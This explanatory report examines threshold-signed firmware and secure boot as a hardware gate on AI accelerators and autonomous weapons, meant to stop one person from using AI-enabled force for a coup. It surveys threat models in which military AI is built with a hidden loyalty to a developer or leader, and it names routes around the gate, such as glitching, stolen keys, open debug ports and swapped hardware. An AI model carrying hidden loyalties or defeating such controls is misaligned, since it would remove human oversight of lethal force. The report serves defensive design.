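# Threshold-signed firmware and secure boot as a gate on AI hardware

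## What the design is and what it is meant to prevent

Threshold-signed firmware is firmware that a device will run only if at least k of n named, independent parties have signed it. Firmware is the code that starts and manages a chip or device, beneath the operating system. Many devices already use secure boot, a check at power-on that rejects firmware without a valid signature from a key the device trusts. That key usually belongs to the manufacturer, and this design puts the group of signers in the manufacturer's place. Hardware built this way is called a firmware gate in this report. The gate could be built into accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic of AI, such as data-centre GPUs, or into weapon computers, the onboard computers that run perception, navigation or targeting software in a weapon or drone.

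The design is meant to keep one person from deciding alone to use automated force in a new way. Suppose a head of government, a general or an executive at the firm that supplies the AI wants a fleet of armed drones to attack a kind of target that nobody else has agreed to. Some members of a human crew may refuse, but if software flies the drones, he needs only a new software file and the access to install it.

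### Why soldiers were a check

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators rely on other people to carry out their orders. They argue that military coups are rarely even attempted in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The expectation matters because a soldier who thinks his comrades will refuse to join a coup has good reason to refuse as well.

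When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers went to the National Assembly, and civilians formed a human barrier around it while lawmakers voted to nullify the decree. Nobody fired, and the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank in Washington, credits both the crowds and the troops' restraint, so the episode cannot show how much the soldiers' reluctance mattered by itself. Still, armed robots would not have been reluctant unless someone had built them to be. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same difficulty from nuclear history, where it says human control was necessary to avoid a world war. It leaves open whether military AI can permit that sort of disobedience.

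Fully autonomous forces would take the recruiting out of a coup. They need not make up the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters kept everyone else from intervening. Davidson and colleagues describe four routes:

- A leader has the military's AI systems built to obey him personally.
- A developer hides a loyalty to himself in systems that the military then buys.
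- An attacker hacks systems already in service.
- A small group secretly builds a new force.

All four assume AI that is well beyond today's and better than top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and cyber offence. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has a similar worry about too few "fingers on the button", since a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

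In some attacks, software already chooses the target, though people still launch the weapons. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) dates what were probably the first killings by autonomous drones to about 2024, when ten machines attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no radio link flew into Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Its operators had launched it towards a petrol station, and its software then picked the object to hit, most likely propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation relayed in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. That fits the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, which Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) sets out: one that, once active,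 selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. Operators on both sides still usually designate the target themselves, and software takes over in the last seconds.

No treaty requires it to remain anywhere. States met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide on rules for autonomous weapons, under a convention that requires every member's agreement. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the meeting settled on two more years of talks (Mother Jones, *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations*, 2026).

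### From shared orders to shared code

Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They see two ways to do this. An army could keep its ordinary chain of command and put each small group of autonomous weapons under a different junior officer, so that a general could move a large force only through those officers. Or a large group of weapons could act as a single unit, but only on orders that several people have approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might also have a veto. The proposal also calls for several independent suppliers, and a hard-coded remote off-switch that does not rely on a neural network having learned the right behavior.

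Their other main safeguard is to train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, which they acknowledge is difficult. Today's military systems only follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for legality. Commanders may not trust a machine to decide that an order is illegal. A leader could also use good AI advice to draft a justification that the machine would accept.

The firmware gate applies the idea of several approvers to code. Like the off-switch, it does not depend on the AI's judgement. Its effect varies across the four routes. It directly obstructs an official who wants to replace the fleet's software and a hacker who wants to install code that survives a restart. It does not stop a hidden loyalty in a model that the signers have already approved, because signers can vet only what they can inspect. A secret factory can build its robots without any gate. A commander who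 gives a criminal order to properly approved software needs no new signature, so the gate could supplement shared command but not replace it.

### The terms, on one drone

An army might approve a drone for attacking armoured vehicles. The drone's weapon computer recognises them with a neural network, whose weights are the many millions of numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to an image. Someone could make the drone recognise buses instead by training new weights and copying the new file over the old one. The firmware runs beneath the network. It starts the chip when the power comes on and begins loading everything else.

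A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from a file. In the widely used SHA-256 standard, it is 256 bits long. Changing a single weight in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. So someone can approve the whole file by approving its hash.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Write m for the file, H(m) for its hash, sk for the signer's private key and pk for the public key stored in the drone. The signer computes

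s = Sign(sk, H(m))

and the drone computes

Verify(pk, H(m), s),

which succeeds only if the holder of sk signed exactly that hash. Swap the armoured-vehicle weights for the bus weights and H(m) changes, so the old signature fails. Under a rule of three signers out of five, the person who wants the bus weights must now persuade three people, any of whom can ask what they are for. This works only if the check covers the weights file as well as the firmware, and in most designs that does not follow automatically.

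### Two ways of sharing control

An older and more familiar way to require several people's cooperation is to encrypt the weights, so that the model can run only after the keyholders release a key. Until then, a copy of the encrypted file is useless. Once the key is released, the machine must hold the weights in readable form somewhere to calculate with them.

A firmware gate leaves the approved software readable, so anyone can copy, study or publish it, but they cannot make the gated machine run an altered version. The only secrets are the signers' private keys, which never need to be on the drone. The gate restricts what software a particular machine can run, whoever made the software, whereas encryption restricts who can use a particular model on any machine.

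The drone wreckage from Zaporizhzhia shows the difference between encryption and a firmware gate. Ukrainian officials said the drone's computer was unencrypted, so specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code specifying what the drone had been trained to attack. Encryption would have made those files unreadable, provided the Russian makers kept the key out of reach. A firmware gate alone would have left the files readable but stopped the specialists from loading different targeting software without the signers' approval.

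*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor, through which all data to and from the accelerator must pass. The processor would accept a firmware update only if k of n authorised parties had signed it. The firmware would be open source, so that a chip's owner could compile it and see what it does. The same processor could also encrypt a model's weights so that they work only on specified other devices of the same kind. The design is meant for international agreements on AI rather than protection against coups, but the mechanism is the same.

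### Theft, rebuilding and altered hardware

Three tests separate the two designs, each of them a way in which a determined person might get around the other keyholders or signers.

A thief could steal weights, signing keys or chips. Encryption is meant to protect against the theft of weights, because a gate on the original machine can't stop a thief from running a copy elsewhere. The gate itself is vulnerable to the theft of signing keys, since a thief with k of them can approve anything. A thief who steals a chip has unlimited time alone with the hardware.

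Rebuilding means making or obtaining another AI that does the same job. The official in the drone example may not need the army's model if he can train a recogniser for buses himself or download one. Encrypting the original weights does not prevent this. A gate may still stop him, because the new model has to run on something, and if the only armed drones within reach are gated, he still needs the signers' approval.

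The remaining test is whether the protection holds when an attacker alters or replaces the hardware. He might disturb the chip's supply voltage at the instant it checks a signature, so that the check wrongly passes, or he might swap the gated computer for one without a gate. This is the most serious test for the firmware gate, which works only if the attacker has to use a particular machine. Switching computers helps him much less if the weights are encrypted, because he still lacks the key.

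### Data centres and weapons

How much the gate hinders an insider depends on where the hardware is. In a data centre, he would mostly be commanding automated workers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, and an insider with sole use of them might turn them to hacking or weapons design. Work on that scale needs a great many accelerators, which come from a highly concentrated supply chain. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives both facts as reasons for placing controls there. It adds that data centres typically have cameras already, and that tampering with a large fraction of the accelerators in one would probably be hard to hide. An insider also could not replace tens of thousands of these chips quickly.

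A weapon is much easier to refit than a data centre. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small general-purpose machine sold to students, developers and startups from $249, according to Hindustan Times. A gate on one module would do little to stop a workshop that had spares, and a thousand replacements would cost about $250,000, a trivial sum for a general or a chief executive. The labour is a more serious obstacle. Someone has to open a thousand drones, fit the new computers and get them working with the motors, cameras and warheads, and the technicians may ask questions or refuse. Even a gate that a technician can defeat in an hour would therefore make one man's decision depend on a crew again. That protection is weaker than the one a data centre offers, and it lasts only as long as refitting needs people.

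### What exists and what is only proposed

Single-vendor secure boot, in which a device runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer, is ordinary technology. Some devices add rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that stops them from running older signed code. Some small devices also require firmware to have several signers, but no AI accelerator or weapon computer is known to enforce such a rule.

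For accelerators, designs exist on paper and work on building them has begun. The 2024 proposal came with an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, though Petrie and colleagues say they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. They were confident that some version of the scheme is technically feasible but unsure how secure it could be made at an acceptable cost.

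Time is a further obstacle. The follow-up report set 2027 as the date by which such systems should be ready for large-scale use, in time for the data centres planned for the second half of the decade. Changing the firmware on existing chips would be quicker, but secure boot means that only the chip's maker can sign the change. For controls built into new chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to get them into all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips without them stop being useful for frontier AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. If it started at the end of 2026, the older chips would stop being useful for frontier AI between late 2030 and late 2034.

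## How a chip checks code before running it

A firmware gate would extend the secure boot that many chips already have, so its strength depends on how secure boot works. When a GPU or a drone's computer powers on, its firmware sits in storage that an attacker may have rewritten. Chip makers therefore put the first instructions in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can rewrite because its contents are fixed during manufacture. The ROM program and a stored value that identifies the right public key form the root of trust. The device trusts both without checking them and uses them to check everything else.

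### From power-on to running code

The stored value usually sits in fuses, microscopic elements that each hold one bit and can change from 0 to 1 but never back. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the manual for its Jetson modules, gives the example of a fuse value of 1, which can later become 3 or 5 but not 4, because 4 would need the last bit to return to 0. To save fuses, the maker burns in only a hash of the public key, h = H(pk). A common size for an RSA key is 3,072 bits, while its SHA-384 hash is 384 bits. The key travels with the firmware, and neither the key nor the hash is secret.

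The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot* sets out a typical sequence. The project is an industry body, founded by Facebook, Intel and Rackspace, that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware. With m₁ for the first piece of firmware and s₁ for its signature, the sequence runs:

1. Power reaches the chip, and its processor starts running the program in ROM.
2. The ROM program copies pk, m₁ and s₁ from storage into memory inside the chip.
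3. It computes H(pk) and compares the result with h.
4. If they match, it computes H(m₁) and runs Verify(pk, H(m₁), s₁).
5. If the signature is valid, it hands control to m₁, usually a small bootloader whose job is to load the next piece.
6. The bootloader checks the next piece, m₂, in a similar way, and so on towards the operating system.

An attacker can write his own firmware, sign it with his own key and store his public key beside it. The signature would be valid, but the hash of his key would not match the one stored in the fuses. Without the copying in step 2, the ROM program would read the firmware from external storage once to check it and again to run it, and an attacker with equipment wired to the storage chip could swap the files between the two reads.

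Each link in this chain depends on the one before, so the protection ends at any bootloader that doesn't check what it loads, even if the bootloader itself has a valid signature. The Open Compute Project recommends adding a link near the top, a signed list of keys called a key manifest. The root private key, which matches the fuses, signs only this list, and the keys on the list sign the firmware. Engineers can then release firmware without using the root private key, which can stay in a secure module with no network connection.

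*Armed to Boot* (2023), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes the process on real servers. The chip maker Ampere had already burned a hash of its own key into fuses in the servers' processors to verify the earliest firmware. Cloudflare arranged for a hash of its key to be added to the fuses to verify the UEFI, the firmware that prepares a machine and starts its operating system. When engineers installed an unsigned UEFI image, the server restarted repeatedly and never reached the operating system. Each server now needs valid signatures from both companies to start, though they sign different code. The exception is a server's first UEFI start in the factory, when it accepts this firmware whatever its signature because it has not yet stored Cloudflare's key. Anyone relying on this check therefore also has to trust the production line.

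Under the Open Compute Project's rules, a device that rejects its firmware should log the failure and look for another copy, in backup storage or over a connection such as USB, rather than just restart endlessly. It should keep trying, so that one corrupted file does not permanently disable it. Every replacement must pass the same signature check, because otherwise an attacker could damage the main copy and supply their own as the backup. A gated drone with no approved firmware would stay grounded until someone supplied it. The signers want this, but a saboteur could also ground the drone by corrupting every copy it holds.

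Secure boot checks code only as it loads. If approved firmware contains a bug, an attacker may take control of the running device after every check has passed, and keep it until the next restart. A valid signature shows only that the keyholder signed the code, not that the code is safe.

### Refusing and reporting

A device can also record what it loads without refusing anything. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, stores the hash and runs the code whatever the hash turns out to be. A common method uses a register R that software can extend but not overwrite:

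R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(m)),

where ‖ means joining two values end to end. Malicious code can add further entries once it is running, but it cannot remove the entry made before it started. Attestation turns the record into evidence. The device signs its measurements with a private key that never leaves the chip and sends them to a verifier, who compares them with the values expected from approved code.

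If someone installed an altered bootloader on a drone, secure boot would stop the bootloader from running. Measured boot would record the alteration accurately but still let the drone take off. That record is useful only if a verifier requests it and can act on it, and a drone out of radio contact has no such verifier.

In data centres, NVIDIA's recent GPUs offer confidential computing, a mode that protects data from the machine's operator while the chips work on it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party first checks a report from the CPU on the software it has loaded and a report from the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after this check, called attestation, succeeds. A model's owner can therefore withhold its weights from a machine that reports the wrong firmware.

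This protects the model but leaves the machine free for other work. Petrie and Aarne note that attestation makes a record of what ran harder to falsify, but does not prevent a developer from running different software without those controls.

### NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) state in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the generations that include the H100 and B200, run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. They also state that once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset.

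The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how a GPU checks its firmware at startup. The FSP is a small processor inside the GPU that starts from its own ROM as soon as the power comes on. The driver, the host computer's software for operating the GPU, waits for the FSP to finish starting. It then sends the FSP the location of a first firmware image, along with a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts that image, which verifies and loads the main firmware. The main firmware runs on another internal processor, the GPU System Processor, and manages the GPU's resources.

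These firmware files normally arrive with the driver, so they sit on a computer that the GPU's owner controls. The owner can edit them, but the edited files will fail the check. But the public key comes from the same computer, so the check is secure only if the FSP also compares that key with something fixed inside the chip. The kernel documentation does not describe this comparison.

On some boards, a separate chip may check the FSP's firmware before the FSP's own ROM checks it again, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* That chip also controls updates to the board's firmware storage.

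Outsiders have had to infer much of this from indirect evidence. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied the H100 by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls to its closed software and comparing the results with its patents. They attribute the forum reply to an NVIDIA engineer and rely on it for the boot order. Their sources conflict in places. An NVIDIA talk assigned attestation to the FSP, whereas the patents assign it to another security processor, SEC2. The kernel documentation describes no role for SEC2 in starting Blackwell's main firmware, but Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that SEC2 can start it.

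A customer who trusts NVIDIA can ignore these details, since both processors belong to NVIDIA. They matter more to signers who want to confirm for themselves that only approved code can run. Petrie and Aarne consider the processors on the GPU especially promising places to add controls, because they have direct access to the chip's state and are hard for an attacker to reach. They write that each GPU reportedly has between 10 and 40 small processor cores of this general type. They also warn that auditors may struggle to verify firmware on a proprietary chip.

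NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each H100 during manufacture. At startup, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its attestation reports, so different firmware should produce a different key. Gu and colleagues found that a report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier's software checks a chain of five certificates that leads back to NVIDIA and uses an NVIDIA service to see whether any have been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's list of expected values and compares the records with them one by one.

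A single company, NVIDIA, vouches for the chip, signs its firmware and publishes the list of correct firmware measurements. An independent group could publish a shorter list of the NVIDIA releases it accepts. A model's owner could then check a GPU's report against that list and refuse to send weights if the GPU is running anything else. This would require no change to the chip, and the GPU itself would still accept every release that its own checks allow.

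### Jetson modules in drones and robots

The company that builds a drone or robot around one of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers sets up secure boot itself. It generates the signing keys, burns the hash of the public key into the module's fuses and signs the boot files. If it never burns the fuses, secure boot stays off. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, for the Orin modules, states that the installation command installs unsigned images if the company leaves out one option.

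A maker has some reason to skip the procedure. Fuse burning is irreversible, and burning interdependent fuses in the wrong order can leave a module inoperable. NVIDIA calls fuse burning high-risk and strongly recommends a trial run first. A company assembling cheap drones in a hurry may decide that the protection isn't worth the risk of ruining modules.

Investigators could read the files on the Jetson Orin in the Zaporizhzhia drone, but this does not show whether the drone's makers had turned on secure boot, because signed files can still be read.

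Even with the fuses burned, the hardware check covers only the first part of the software. On Jetson it ends at the bootloader, which uses a separate set of UEFI keys to check what it loads. The product maker has to enable that second check too. A drone could therefore pass every fuse-based check and still load an unapproved operating system or a new weights file.

Jetson Thor, a newer series, accepts up to 16 public keys. Its fuses hold one hash that covers the hashes of all the keys, and the maker can later revoke any of the first 15. Any one of the 16 keys can sign a boot image, which is useful for replacing a leaked key. For shared control, though, this 1-of-16 rule is worse than a single key, because a person who wants unapproved firmware has 16 possible keys to steal or keyholders to persuade instead of one.

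### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Two open-source projects let outsiders read the design of the root of trust. Caliptra, published by the CHIPS Alliance (2025), is a block of circuitry and firmware that chip makers can build into larger chips. According to the CHIPS Alliance, its ROM program hashes the descriptions of the public keys supplied with the firmware, compares the result with a hash in the fuses and stops the boot if they differ. Caliptra's feature list includes authorisation by the device's owner as well as the vendor's secure boot, and the project reports that auditors have examined the circuit design, the ROM and the firmware.

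OpenTitan is an open design for a security chip, which can also be built into a larger chip. Its developers keep the ROM program as simple as possible because they cannot correct it after manufacture. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* explains that the ROM program does a little setup, verifies the next stage and jumps to it. Some stages belong to the "Silicon Creator", the company responsible for the chip, and even the device's current owner cannot change them. This lets a buyer trust a second-hand device without trusting its previous owner. A firmware gate needs much the same separation, with the signing rule in the stages that the owner cannot change.

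Both projects also support ML-DSA-87, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. Someone with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out an RSA private key from the public key and use it to sign any code. Engineers can replace the signature method in ordinary software as that threat approaches, but they cannot rewrite a ROM, so a weapon or accelerator has to ship with a method that will stay secure for as long as the device is in use.

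Publishing a design does not show that a particular chip follows it. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. An open design would at least let the signers examine the code they were relying on.

### What the Open Compute Project requires

Companies that buy servers cannot be sure from a contract alone that a delivered machine contains the firmware they ordered, and the Open Compute Project wrote its requirements for them. The main requirement is that the check start from code that nobody can change and from a key reference that does not depend on changeable code. The device must repeat the check at every boot or reload. Its designers must also ensure that glitching, such as manipulating the supply voltage, cannot defeat the check, though the document largely leaves the method to them.

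Keys leak, so the owner needs a way to revoke them without changing the ROM. Chips usually use another set of fuses to mark revoked keys, and one byte of these fuses can cancel eight keys. Only signed and verified firmware may revoke a key. The device must never revoke its last valid key, because it would then accept no firmware, so a leak of that key has no remedy. Rollback protection is a separate requirement that deals with old firmware whose signature is still valid.

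The Open Compute Project's ownership rule poses a difficulty for a firmware gate. It requires that a buyer be able to take complete control of a device, replacing the supplier's keys with its own, and it forbids manufacturers to keep master unlock keys. This protects a cloud company from its suppliers. But if an army had the same right over its drones, the official whom the signers are supposed to restrain could order his technicians to replace the signers' keys with his. The project also allows devices that need signatures from both the manufacturer and the customer, with neither able to override the other, and a firmware gate would have to build on that arrangement.

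### What must hold before several people sign

Requiring more signers makes an approval harder to obtain but does not stop an attacker who can bypass the check, so three things have to be in place first.

The code that does the checking needs protection from everyone it is supposed to constrain, including the manufacturer. Suppose NVIDIA used a firmware update to add a rule to its GPUs that new firmware needs approval from three of five signers. If the ROM still accepted any firmware with NVIDIA's signature, the company could later release a version without the rule, and GPUs that installed it would no longer require the signers' approval. The rule has to be in the ROM, or in firmware that the ROM will replace only with the signers' approval. Even ROM code can sometimes be changed. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes support for ROM patches stored in fuses, so that mistakes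 in the original code can be fixed. Anyone who can write to those fuses may be able to change the check, so the Open Compute Project forbids ROM patches that the device has not authenticated.

The fuses that store root key hashes also need protection from further writes. An attacker who can burn more fuses is unlikely to turn an existing hash into the hash of his own key, because he can only change zeros to ones. In a 384-bit hash about 192 bits are already 1, and his key's hash would need a 1 in all of those places, which happens by chance about once in 2¹⁹² tries. But devices often have room for spare root keys, and if a slot is blank and writable, he can much more easily burn in a hash of his own. The Open Compute Project warns that an attacker could use a firmware bug to do this, and it requires a way to close the device to further keys. On Jetson, one fuse blocks most later writes, but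 some of the product maker's fuses remain writable, so the signers would need to know which ones.

A gate must also block access through the tools that engineers use for testing and repair. Many chips have a debug port, often a standard type called JTAG, that lets an engineer inspect or control the processor directly. An open port could let someone load code after the signature check, or skip the check. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's GPUs disable JTAG when they run in confidential mode, but a gate would need it closed in every mode. On the Jetson Orin, the product maker has separate fuses for disabling JTAG and for debug authentication, so it could enable secure boot and still leave a debug port open.

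OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* specifies test keys that work only while a device is unlocked for testing or in the state used for returns and repairs. A production device ignores them. The signers would have to control who can move a device into the repair state, where it will accept firmware signed with a test key.

An outsider cannot always tell whether a chip has a way around secure boot. Gu and colleagues read the 16-megabyte range of addresses through which a host computer reaches an H100's control registers, the small stores that hold the GPU's settings and status. In confidential mode, almost every read returned zero, but 1,042 of about 4.2 million returned a value. Some of these registers probably have to stay visible so that the host can manage the GPU. The scan did not try to change any registers, so it does not show that any of them offers a way around secure boot.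 NVIDIA has not published what they all do, so signers who wanted to rule out such a bypass would have to ask the company.

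## Requiring several signers

Once nobody can bypass the check, the device needs a way to tell that enough people have approved a file. It can store a public key for each signer and count their signatures. Or each signer can hold a share of one private key, and together they can make a single signature that the device checks as if one person had made it. The examples here require three signers out of five, so any three can approve a file and any three can block one by refusing to sign. Requiring more of the five to sign makes wrongful approval harder but deadlock more likely.

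### Counting signatures

Petrie and Aarne set out the counting rule in pseudocode. The device stores the number k and a list of authorised signers, each with an identifier and a public key. Whoever installs an update supplies the firmware and a series of pairs, each made up of a signer's identifier and a signature. The device then works through these steps:

1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the firmware and starts an empty set V, which will hold the signers whose approval it has confirmed.
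2. It takes the next pair and skips it if the identifier is not on the list.
3. It also skips the pair if that signer is already in V.
4. Otherwise it checks the signature against that signer's public key and, if the signature is valid, adds the signer to V.
5. It accepts the firmware as soon as V holds k signers. If the pairs run out first, it rejects the firmware.

The third step deals with duplicates. If a device only counted valid signatures, one signer could approve the bus-recognising weights alone by submitting his signature three times. Comparing the signatures would not catch him, because many signature methods let one key make any number of different valid signatures for the same file. In this pseudocode V is a set, so adding a name twice would not enlarge it, and the step mainly saves the device from checking a second signature from the same signer. The step would be necessary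 if a programmer replaced the set with a counter.

The device distinguishes signers only by their identifiers, so an official who controls two entries on the list counts as two signers. Whoever loads the list has to make sure that the five keys are different and that their holders don't all report to the same person. The list and the number k also need as much protection as the checking code, since changing k from three to one would let a single signer approve firmware.

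With this construction, signers can sign weeks apart, on computers with no network connection, and without knowing who else has signed. The device spends a little time checking any invalid signature, but the valid ones still count.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that different updates could need different numbers of signatures. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might take fewer signatures. On the drone, new weights could need four signatures and a new cruising speed three. An approved update could also change the list of signers, the number k or the code that counts signatures. Such a change should need at least as many signatures as any other, because a group that can rewrite the rule can then approve anything.

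### One signature from several shares

The alternative uses Schnorr signatures, a family that includes the widely used Ed25519. Their arithmetic is simple enough that several people can each compute part of a signature and add the parts together.

All the calculations start from a fixed public point B on an elliptic curve. Multiplying B by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the number on today's computers. Here s is the private key and Y = sB is the public key. To sign a message m, a single signer picks a random number r, which he must never use again, and computes

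R = rB, c = H(R ‖ Y ‖ m), z = r + cs.

The signature is the pair (R, z). The device recomputes c and checks that

zB = R + cY.

The equation holds because zB = rB + csB. Someone who does not know s cannot find a z that satisfies it, because c changes unpredictably with R and m.

To share s among five people so that any three can use it, one hides it in a curve f(x) = s + ax + bx², where a and b are random, and gives signer i the value sᵢ = f(i). Three points determine such a curve, but two reveal nothing about s. Suppose s = 7, a = 2 and b = 1. Signers 1, 2 and 3 then hold 10, 15 and 22, and

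3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 1 × 22 = 7.

The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 are called λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. They depend only on which signers take part, since λᵢ is the product of j/(j − i) over the other participants j. Real keys use the same method with remainders after division by a prime slightly larger than 2²⁵². A trusted dealer who creates the shares this way knows s and could sign alone. The signers of a firmware gate should therefore create the shares jointly, so that nobody ever holds the whole key.

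The signers must not reassemble s when they want to sign, because whoever reassembled it could keep it. The FROST protocol avoids this. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, describe two rounds of messages between the signers and a coordinator:

1. Each participating signer i picks two random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator the points Dᵢ = dᵢB and Eᵢ = eᵢB.
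2. The coordinator sends every participant the message m and the full list of points.
3. Each participant computes ρᵢ, a hash of the group's public key, the message, the list of points and his own number. He does the same for the others, adds up all the points Dᵢ + ρᵢEᵢ to get R, and computes c = H(R ‖ Y ‖ m).
4. He returns his share of the signature, zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ·ρᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c, and deletes dᵢ and eᵢ.
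5. The coordinator adds the shares to get z = Σzᵢ and publishes (R, z).

The random parts of the shares add up to the number that gives R when multiplied by B. The remaining parts add up to c·Σλᵢsᵢ = cs. So zB = R + cY, as with one signer, and the device can use its existing check. For Ed25519, Connolly and colleagues require the verifier to multiply both sides by 8, which cancels the effect of some irregular points on the curve. A correctly made FROST signature passes with or without that step.

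The factor ρᵢ ties each signature share to one message and one group of signers, which protects against forgery attacks that worked on earlier threshold Schnorr schemes. Signers also need fresh random numbers for each signature, because reusing them may let an attacker calculate a signer's share of the key.

FROST needs more cooperation among signers than a list of separate signatures does. One participant who returns a bad share makes the joint signature invalid, and one who stops responding halfway through leaves it unfinished. The coordinator can test each share to identify who sent a bad one, but the group then has to start again without that participant. The coordinator also chooses the message, and the protocol leaves it to each signer to check that they want to sign it. Connolly and colleagues published FROST through the Internet Research Task Force as the consensus of its cryptography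 group, but state that it is not a standard.

### Choosing between them

The single signature appears to have an advantage in size, because the list needs five keys and three signatures. An Ed25519 public key takes 32 bytes and a signature 64. The smallest version of ML-DSA, the post-quantum method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised, is ML-DSA-44, which has a public key of 1,312 bytes and a signature of 2,420.

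| Three of five signers | Public keys (bytes) | Signatures (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, list | 160 | 192 |
| Ed25519, threshold signature | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44, list | 6,560 | 7,260 |
| ML-DSA-44, threshold signature | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87, list | 12,960 | 13,881 |

The largest of these lists is about 27 kilobytes, which is trivial for a drone's main computer or an accelerator but may be a tight fit in a very small chip. The list need not use more fuses, because the fuses can hold one hash that covers all five keys, as Jetson Thor does for up to 16.

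The list makes signers more accountable than a FROST signature does. Anyone who reads the approval of the bus-recognising weights can see which three people signed it, and a court or a parliament can ask them why. A FROST signature looks the same whichever three took part. The signers could keep their own record of each session, but the drone would accept the weights without one. Anonymity might protect signers from reprisals, but it would also protect those who approved an abuse of force, which the gate is meant to stop. Neither construction proves that somebody refused to sign. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature is enough to prove an approval, while proving that a party never signed would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds that party's private key.

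If devices store a list of the signers' public keys, every device needs a new list when a signer leaves, and each one accepts the former signer's approval until it receives that list. With a shared key, the signers can create new shares of the same private key for a new group. The public key stays the same, so the devices need no update. But the old shares still work together. If three members of the old group kept theirs, they could still approve firmware, and devices could not distinguish their signatures from the new group's.

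The best reason to use a threshold signature is compatibility with existing chips. Most secure boot code checks one signature at a time. Espressif's *Secure Boot V2* states that the ESP32-H2, a small microcontroller, can hold up to three public keys, but the boot process it describes checks an RSA or ECDSA signature at each stage and doesn't require several keyholders to sign. Counting signatures from different keyholders would need new boot code on that chip. FROST signers could put their joint key into any unmodified bootloader that accepts Ed25519, such as the one from wolfSSL, a maker of security software for small devices. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs check RSA signatures, so their signers would need a threshold version of RSA instead.

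In principle, NVIDIA could divide its existing signing key among five organisations, and GPUs already in use would accept only firmware that three of the five had approved. But because the whole key has already existed, outsiders could not confirm that every copy was gone, and anyone with a surviving copy could sign firmware alone. The five organisations could avoid this problem by generating a new key jointly, but the GPUs would have to trust it in place of the old one, which would probably require new chips.

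The list is the better choice for hardware that engineers are still designing. It shows who approved what, lets a device stop trusting a former signer, and needs no special cryptography. The threshold signature is mainly useful where the checking code is already fixed.

### Threshold signatures and quantum computers

Splitting an Ed25519 key among five people would not protect it against a quantum computer. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) notes that NIST plans to stop allowing its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035. Some accelerators and weapons now in design could still be in service then.

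This is easy with the list. Each signer switches to ML-DSA, and the device counts ML-DSA signatures with the same five steps. The device could also require an older signature alongside each new one, so that an attacker would have to break both methods.

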